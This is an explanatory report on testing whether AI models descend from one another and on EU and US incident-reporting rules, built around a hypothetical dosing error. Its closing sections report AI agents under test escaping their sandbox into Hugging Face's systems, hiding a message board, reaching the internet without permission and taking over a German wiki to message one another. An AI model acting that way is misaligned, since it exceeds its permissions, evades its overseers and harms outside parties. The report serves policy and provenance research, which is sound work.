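The test works because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of units, and if someone moves unit 7 to position 4,000 along with its connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. The starting weights are random and ordinary training treats every position alike, so training was just as likely to produce the shuffled model as the original. A fine-tune, however, keeps its parent's order, so its unit 7 is a slightly altered copy of the parent's unit 7.

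To compare model A with model B, a tester can therefore:

1. measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position;
2. shuffle A's units at random and measure again, 99 times in all;
3. count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is, and call this number k;
4. calculate the p-value, p = (k + 1) / 100.

If the models are independent, A's original order has no special connection to B, and p is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 or any other multiple of 0.01 up to 1. If B is a fine-tune of A, the original order should match B better than every shuffle does, which gives p = 0.01. Independent models would also produce a p-value that low 1% of the time, so a search through 10,000 unrelated models would give about 100 false matches.

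More shuffles would allow smaller p-values but take longer. Zhu and colleagues' faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks whether the partners have the same positions. If a layer has h units and unit i in A pairs with unit π(i) in B, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

The value of r is 1 when every unit pairs with the one in its own position, and close to 0 when the pairing is random. Zhu and colleagues turn each layer's r into a p-value, then combine the layers using Fisher's method, a standard technique that adds up the logarithms of the p-values.

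The researchers tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified every related pair. For Llama 2 and its descendant Code Llama, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's usual number format. For Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.60. The test also linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had continued training for 750 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The test did not falsely match two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

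Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and a shuffle has to move both together or the model breaks. The second test pairs the units of A and B twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its result behaved like a p-value across 141 unrelated pairs, though this is not mathematically guaranteed. The test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

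Neither test can tell a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tunes of the same base get a tiny p-value, just as a base and its fine-tune do. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to classify how closely models are related, as independent, from the same series, or built on the same base. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compare a model with a list of candidate parents. They tested 15 models against 8 candidates and chose the right parent for all 13 models that had one on the list, with no false matches. This is a good result, but the sample was small and came from organisations that had documented their models' parents.

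In the methotrexate case, the hospital has a copy of the weights, so it could hire someone to compare them with the main open-weight models and confirm which one the contractor started from. The comparison would not reveal the eleven other clinics, because their copies are on private machines.

### Comparing answers

When a company serves a model only through its own interface, outsiders cannot inspect the weights. They can compare the model's answers with another model's, but a simple measure of similarity is misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's word probabilities were closer to those of the first Llama, an unrelated model, than to those of Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2.

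Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by adding control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and the controls. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would complete them in the same way. The tester then records how often each model's first token matches the suspect's:

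μ = number of matching first tokens / number of prompts.

Suppose the possible parent matches on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%), and the closest control on 900 (30%). A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 3,000) ≈ 8.1,

where 0.35 is the average of the two rates. For a single comparison at the usual 5% level, anything above about 1.64 counts as a real difference. The possible parent has to beat every control, and Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

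They tried the method on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, which together held more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of the test's predicted parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real parent-child links that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, models of 1–4 billion weights | Recall, models of 1–4 billion weights | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall, models under 1 billion |
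|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, the test had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall. With more prompts, it found more of the real links but also linked models that were similar but unrelated. Using 500 prompts on which the known models disagreed gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones.

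The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues cut them to four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Without other medical models among the controls, a test of the contractor's model might mistake ordinary medical vocabulary for evidence that two models are related. Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are derivatives. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were, so a regulator checking thousands of mostly unrelated services should expect a larger share of its matches to be false.

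Several newer methods address parts of this problem. *Stemma* (2026) separates a model from its deployment settings to recognise the same model behind different system prompts. The tester needs the known model's word probabilities, but only ordinary text from the suspected model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a set of possible sources with a statistical guarantee, whereas other methods pick the single best match. A safety reviewer may prefer a short list, since missing the right relative is much worse than having to test three candidates. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tries to work out which model came first from the probability each model assigns to a chosen answer, but some hosts don't reveal those probabilities.

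A developer that still has its original training data can use a more exact test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses that data to test whether another model was trained independently of the developer's, or whether a text came from a derivative. The tests are expensive to run, and developers seldom publish their training data, so an outside investigator would usually have to ask the developer to run them.

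### Fingerprints that developers plant

Before releasing a model, a developer can also make its derivatives easier to identify. One common method is to train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If someone else's model later gives the same answer to that prompt, it was probably derived from the developer's model.

Ordinary changes to a model can erase its fingerprint. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of light fine-tuning completely removed one older fingerprint, Chain&Hash, and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable. Merging the marked model with a mathematics model quickly erased both, while KinGuard's own fingerprint survived the merges almost intact. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantization and most survived fine-tuning on general instructions or doctor-patient conversations.

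A fingerprint may be less likely to survive heavy compression. *SIF* (2026) tested one for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The match rate was 0.89 at 8 bits but 0.49 at 4 bits, and the older methods in the comparison did worse. The hospital's copy runs at 4 bits, so a missing fingerprint would be weak evidence that it came from somewhere else.

Planted fingerprints can't help identify models that were released without one. The checker also needs the secret prompt, and a host that learned the prompt could block it. A developer might therefore prefer to run the check itself, which is a conflict of interest if a regulator suspects that the fault lies in the developer's own base model.

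### Distillation, merges and heavy retraining

Tests that look for shared weights can't detect distillation if the student started from its own random weights. Even if it learned everything from its teacher's answers, such a student counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. A student that starts with some of its teacher's weights is easier to detect, and their second test linked distilgpt2 to GPT-2. Some newer methods, including *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares patterns inside the models, have been tested on distilled models. In 2025, Horwitz and colleagues still described tracing distillation and merges as largely unexplored.

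Merges have since become more tractable, at least when the possible parents are known. Bin Adil and Aamir start by subtracting the common base model's weights from each parent's weights and from the merge's. If d₁ and d₂ are the two parents' differences from the base, a simple merge should differ from it by about

αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂,

and they look for the α that fits best. For one published merge with a more complicated recipe, they recovered each parent's share to within 0.011 of the stated value. The method needs the real parents among its candidates, and a private fine-tune like the contractor's would not be there.

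Heavy retraining weakens some signals more than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older measures of weight similarity fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, while its own measure stayed close to 1. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training one base model on children's stories and, separately, on computer code, then did the same with an unrelated base model as a decoy. Several existing tests mostly responded to the subject of the new training data, and could miss a true descendant whose training had moved from ordinary web text to code.

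A test that detects that two models are related may not show how closely. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared its measure of distance with the number of steps between models in the documented family tree of 18 image models, including five merges. The correlation across all 153 pairs was 0.46, so the measure is only a rough guide to the number of steps.

A high similarity score can also lead to a false accusation. In January 2026, the head of another company alleged that the South Korean firm Upstage had based its Solar Open 100B model on one from China's Zhipu AI. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. These weights are a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. Upstage denied the allegation and showed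 its training logs and saved checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, according to Digital Today. *solar vs glm*, an analysis of the two models, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one came from the other. The 96.8% figure meant little without knowing how similar unrelated models are, which is why Zhu and colleagues use shuffles and Nikolić and colleagues use controls.

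### When a company does not name its base model

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

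That would make Composer 2 a harder case than Llemma. Llemma's developers added about 37.5% to the training of Llama 2, while Cursor's figures imply that it added about 300% to the training of Kimi K2.5. The comparison is crude, because the Llemma figure is based on tokens and the Composer 2 figure on computing. Some of Kimi's faults may have survived Cursor's training intact and others may have disappeared, so Robinson's "quarter" isn't an estimate of how many remain in Composer 2.

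If a researcher had published a serious fault in Kimi K2.5 just before the disclosure, Composer 2's users would not have known that it might affect them. Asking a hosted model for its name is unreliable, since the host can instruct it to give any name, and a distilled model may repeat its teacher's. Nikolić and colleagues' test and *Stemma* also assume that nobody is disguising the answers. Cursor has since become more open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company described Composer 2's training in a paper and used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, again starting from Kimi's open weights.

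### Records that could travel with a model

Publishers could save investigators much of this work by attaching records to the model file. The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A common type, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Identical files always have the same hash, while changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The contractor's twelve customers could compare hashes to learn within minutes whether they run the same file.

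A hash cannot show that two models are related, though. The six 4-bit conversions that *Scale-QLoRA* compared would have six hashes with nothing in common, although they came from the same weights.

A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but it doesn't show where the weights came from.

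An AI bill of materials can record that. It lists what went into an AI system, in a format that software can search. Software companies already keep similar lists to find every product containing a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for these lists, now cover AI models, and CycloneDX has fields for a component's ancestors, descendants and variants. A useful bill for the hospital's model might contain the following.

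| Part of the bill | What it would record | Whom it would help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, exact version and hash | Others who built on the same version |
| Fine-tuning | Contractor, version of the clinic letters, hash of the resulting weights | The eleven other clinics, through the contractor |
| Quantization | Software, settings and hash of the 4-bit file | Anyone running exactly the same file |
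| Deployment | Versions of the system prompt, filters and serving software | Other deployments with the same settings |

For a distilled model, the bill would also need to name the teacher and the set of answers used for training. For a merged model, it would need to list each parent model and its share of the merge.

A bill of materials, like a model card, is only as accurate as the information its author enters. A contractor could sign a bill that names the wrong parent, and the signature would still be valid. When weights are available, a library could guard against this by comparing each uploaded model's weights with those of its stated parent and asking the publisher about any mismatch. It could not do this for a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

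Horwitz and colleagues doubt that documentation rules would work. They compare documentation to code comments, which few people write even though everybody recommends them, and note that new rules would do nothing for the millions of undocumented models already online. This objection is strongest for records that people must write by hand. Fine-tuning software has to load the parent's weights, so it could record their hash automatically. Laufer and colleagues found many automatically generated model cards, which suggests that publishers accept documentation when software writes it for them.

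### Relatives that do not share the fault

A tiny p-value from Zhu and colleagues' test is overwhelming evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't measure how similarly they behave. Llemma descends from Llama 2, but its long further training may have removed some of Llama 2's mistakes and added others. The experiments on inherited faults showed that related models often share a general weakness but fail on different questions.

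Models can also share an error even when they pass every test of independence. A distilled student may have learned its teacher's dosing error, or two companies may have trained separate models on the same muddled web page.

A false match can therefore still be useful to a safety reviewer. If Nikolić and colleagues' test links two unrelated medical models, a company that relies on the result to enforce a licence will accuse the wrong developer. But a reviewer looking for the methotrexate error will have found a model that tends to answer like the faulty one, and it would be sensible to ask that model about methotrexate too.

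## What does AI law require when one version of a model fails?

When one version of a model fails, AI law usually requires a report on that version, if it requires one at all. Neither the EU's rules nor California's require the reporter to list related models. The closest thing to a review of related models is in a voluntary EU code, which covers only the most advanced models and the largest risks. In the hospital example, the EU's AI Act and the American state laws now in force probably would not have required anyone to report the overdose.

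### When two versions count as one model

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and releases it in the EU under its own name. Of these providers, only those whose models carry "systemic risk" have to report incidents. This is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

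The number of models a developer has under the Act depends on when two versions count as the same model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. A developer's chat version, its compressed version and next month's update would all count as one model. The Commission takes this broad view because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to draw a line between one model and the next.

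Under this reading, a developer cannot escape its duties by renaming an update. However, it can name the right model in a report without naming the version, which is the detail that reviewers of related models need most.

Another rule applies when somebody else makes the changes. The contractor in the hospital example is a downstream modifier, and becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used for the original training:

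C(modification) > C(original) / 3.

Suppose the contractor's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the clinic letters total 20 million tokens and the contractor trains on them once, the fine-tuning takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the threshold. The contractor would need 5 trillion tokens of letters to reach it.

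Cursor's Composer 2 would have met the test, at about nine times the threshold by Cursor's own figures. But the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and calls it primarily forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. In the example, not knowing the original amount would lower the contractor's threshold by a factor of about seven, but its fine-tuning would still fall short by a factor of roughly 35,000.

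A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for such models, including incident reporting. For general-purpose models, the company only has to document the modification, such as the new training data. This documentation would be a useful record of the model's lineage, but nearly all companies that modify models stay below the threshold and don't have to produce it.

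The amount of compute a modification uses is a poor guide to whether it adds a fault. Light fine-tuning or compression can weaken a model's refusals, and merging two models or rewriting a system prompt requires no training. All of these would fall far below the Commission's threshold of a third of the original compute. The threshold does let a small firm work out its legal position from a single number. It is also only indicative, so a low-compute modification that removed a model's safeguards could in principle still count as a significant change in systemic risk. Faulty modifications that fall below the threshold matter most when weights are openly released, because the original developer may not know that the modified model exists.

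It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface but keep the resulting weights themselves. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who counts as the modifier. If it is the developer, the customer's fine-tune is another version of the developer's own model.

The guidelines seem not to have changed since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for them, 28 April and 18 July. But the European Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version of 18 July 2025, which matches the details Mayer Brown describes. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the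 Commission intends to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice requires in a report

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details, and providers can sign it as one way to show that they comply. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a copy of the text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

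The Code's glossary defines "model" more flexibly than the guidelines do. Under its definition, one model may have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and which versions a rule covers depends on the context. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In a comparison of two models, it means a single version of each.

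A "similar model" is one that the company assumes, based on the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and means of acting. The definition does not depend on shared ancestry, so a rival's unrelated model can count as similar, while a heavily retrained derivative may not. This approach has some merit because unrelated models often make the same mistakes. Its weakness is that the company decides what is similar, and two models can perform similarly on general tests even if only one has the fault.

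The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
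| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can add a root cause analysis later, along with any connected patterns it has noticed, such as a series of near misses. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final version within 60 days of the resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

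The Code's list refers to "the model involved" and has no entry for related models. A thorough root-cause analysis would often implicate them anyway, because a company that traces a failure to its original training data implies that other models trained on the same data may also be faulty. However, the company doesn't have to name those models or tell the people who run them.

If the hospital's base model had carried systemic risk, its developer would have had 15 days to report the patient's stay in intensive care, but it would first have had to learn of it. Under the Code, companies should look for incidents in media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases, and tell downstream modifiers and users how to report directly. A contractor hasn't signed the Code, so the Code doesn't oblige it to use that channel.

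Companies may also add similar incidents to their report on the first one if those incidents happen within the reporting period and the company meets the first incident's deadlines. If a patient at a second clinic took methotrexate daily, a week after the first patient did, the developer could cover both overdoses in one report. This would help an official see the connection, but it is optional, and the Code does not define a similar incident. One developer might group the two overdoses because the drug was the same, while another might wait until it had traced both to the same file.

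### How one model's failure can reopen another's assessment

Two provisions of the Code require a company to re-examine one model because of something that happened to another. Both concern the Model Report, in which a company explains to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model". To make the update, the company must reassess the model's systemic risks, except where earlier work is still valid. A company could therefore have to reassess its own model because a competitor's had failed. Including near misses is also unusual, since the Code's reporting deadlines apply only after actual harm. The measure has two weaknesses.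 It sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable amount of time", and it applies only if the incident seriously undermines the company's earlier reasoning, so a company that considers a rival's accident irrelevant has nothing to update.

Appendix 2 is more specific. It lets a company do less work on a new model by comparing it with one that it has already found acceptable, called a safe reference model. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if:

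1. the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference on light tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences;
3. the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The company may then skip outside evaluation of the new model for that risk. If the model meets the standard for every risk identified, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

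Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model called Atlas for the risk of large-scale cyberattacks and then releases Atlas Mini, which scores lower on the relevant tests. The developer treats Mini as similarly safe. In March, an incident shows that Atlas is much better at breaking into networks than the assessment had found. The developer can no longer call the risk acceptable, so Atlas loses its status as a safe reference. By September, the developer must either find another safe reference for Mini or do all the work it had skipped.

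This is the closest existing rule to a related-model review, because one model's failure leads to a check on specific others by a fixed date. It can work because the company already had to justify the comparison in Mini's Model Report to use the shortcut, so anyone who reads the reports can list the models that relied on Atlas. No such list exists for the contractor's twelve customers.

The rule still falls well short of a general duty to check related models. It covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control or large-scale cyberattacks, so a dosing error in one hospital would almost certainly fall outside it. It applies only to models for which the company used the shortcut. If Mini had gone through its own full assessment, Atlas's failure would not trigger the six-month rule, even if the two shared the fault. Fine-tunes by outside developers are not covered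 either, unless the developer is another signatory with full information about Atlas.

Six months is also long compared with reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The company may keep Mini on the market in the meantime, unless another rule forbids it or the company decides against it. If the company finds a new reference model, it never has to test Mini for the fault found in Atlas. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can qualify as a reference without ever having had a full assessment under the Code, provided the company knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

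The comparison assumes that a less capable model is no more dangerous, which is doubtful. A compressed copy can score no higher than the original on capability tests and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The third condition would catch such a change, but only if the company had tested for it.

### What Article 73 would require of the contractor

Article 73 of the AI Act fits the hospital better. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products, that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers of these systems must report death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The usual deadline is 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

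The contractor could be the provider even though it is far below the one-third threshold, because that threshold decides who is responsible for the model. Whoever turns a model into a product and sells it under their own name is responsible for the product, however little training they did. If the contractor sold the clinics a high-risk prescribing tool, it would have to investigate a serious incident, and the hospital, as the tool's user, would have to tell the contractor about it promptly.

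Article 20 of the Act might also help the eleven other clinics. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct or withdraw the system and inform the organisations using it. That would cover every buyer of the same tool. But a second contractor who had built another tool on the same base model would not be informed, and neither provision requires the first contractor to tell the base model's developer.

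If the tool legally counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the overdose goes through the existing reporting system for medical devices. An AI report, if anyone files one, could then go to a different authority from the device report.

None of this applies to the hospital yet, because a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 73 has little practical effect until then. A system in use before its date would still be exempt unless its design changed significantly, although Mayer Brown considers the position of public authorities unclear. A private clinic that installed the contractor's tool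 in 2026 and never changed it could therefore still be exempt in 2029.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The main duties are more than a year away, so the Commission has time to explain how a provider should describe a product whose fault may have come from someone else's model.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

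The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

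SB 53 counts the computing used to modify a model towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whether the developer fine-tunes its own model or someone else's. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. To qualify, the hospital's contractor would have to use about 100 million times as much computing as its fine-tuning took. Its fine-tuned copy of a frontier model might still be a frontier model, but the contractor would have no duty to report on it.

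The table compares SB 53 with the two EU regimes.

| | EU, systemic-risk models (Article 55 and the Code) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The model's provider | The product's provider | The frontier developer |
| What triggers a report | Serious harm in which the model was directly or indirectly involved | Serious harm linked to the product | A critical safety incident, in most cases one with death or injury |
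| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Versions made by the developer | Part of the same model | Depends on the product | Later training counts towards the threshold |
| Versions made by others | The modifier is responsible above an indicative one third of the original compute | Whoever sells the product is responsible, whatever the compute | The modifier is responsible only if it used over 10²⁶ operations itself |
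| Must the report name related models? | No, though the cause and any connected patterns may involve them | No general duty | No |

California's form is much shorter than the EU's. It asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can use the same reporting channel, so the doctor could send in a report even though no company had to, but the event would not meet the state's definition.

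New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask whether a company checked its other models after an incident, while a 72-hour notice would come too early to include that information. The revenue and compute thresholds would exclude the hospital's contractor in both states. A federal AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026, would apply only if Congress passed it.

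### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. OpenAI describes the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. Some were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They set up a hidden message board in Artifactory, another company's package-management software that OpenAI ran internally, then shared ways of reaching the internet and looked for the answers elsewhere.

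Two models took part in the break-in. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was responsible for most of it. Agents running the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers' versions, so the Sol involved was a variant of the one customers use, even though it had the same name.

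OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to a breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed the events publicly on 21 July. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), it also disclosed them to the AI Office. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of such filings, so outsiders cannot easily check which versions OpenAI named.

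Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident, and the legal texts allow either reading. Herbosch and Bastians argue that the AI Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took the opposite view in July and called for better rules on sharing information.

One difficulty is whether this kind of harm must be reported. The Code has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which OpenAI, a signatory, would have had to meet by 25 July if the five days began when it made the connection. That deadline would make little sense if such breaches weren't reportable. But the Code also provides that the Act's definitions take priority, and the Act's list of serious incidents doesn't mention cyberattacks. The break-in would have to count as something on that list,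 such as serious harm to property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law if it exposed personal data. In July, the broadcaster KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. OpenAI later wrote that they had obtained "limited private data".

The other difficulty is that the model responsible, Internal Model 1, may fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In a July statement quoted by KQED, OpenAI called the unreleased model "pre-release". In August, the company described it as an internal research model that it had never intended to release. The August description makes it easier to argue that the Act did not cover the model.

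Internal Model 1's lineage could change the answer, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large training run as the same model. If Internal Model 1 came from the same run as a model already on the EU market, it would arguably be a version of that model and not a separate research project. In its account, OpenAI compares Internal Model 1's scale with GPT-5.6 Sol's but does not say which training run it came from. If Sol was on the EU market by the time of the break-in, the AI Office has a simpler argument, because Sol itself took part. An incident caused only by an unrelated, unreleased model would be much harder to bring under the Act.

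Mission Local's Brandon Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. No one was injured, which rules out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. The part about deceiving the developer comes closest. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but that part also requires deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

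Officials had other ways to get information. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to the news service MLex (2026). These requests went well beyond the family of the model that failed. They make sense if the Commission suspected that any sufficiently capable agent might fail in the same way. OpenAI has warned that many other companies' models will soon reach comparable capabilities.

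OpenAI's response included several parts of a related-model review, though no AI law clearly required one. The company locked away Internal Model 1's weights and paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. It also tested the effect of deployment conditions and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This gives some reassurance about the public versions, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after the event.

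OpenAI's new monitoring rules select models by capability instead of ancestry. They require monitoring the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. This criterion resembles the Code's idea of a similar model, and it fits a failure that OpenAI attributes partly to stronger models persisting with impossible tasks. It would work poorly for the methotrexate error, because a small model can repeat a wrong dose as easily as a large one.

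The earliest warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. No harm to anyone outside OpenAI was known at that point, so this was at most a near miss, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. Under Measure 7.6, however, a near miss in a similar model can be a reason to reassess a model already on the market. Whether the May events met that standard depends on how much they undermined OpenAI's earlier reasoning about its released models. The people who handled the July security problem did not know how significant the message board was, so they could not consider whether it called for a reassessment.

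In a second case soon after, researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived. The takeover happened in the spring and OpenAI acknowledged it publicly on 5 September, so the report's arrival date matters for whether the company reported "without undue delay".

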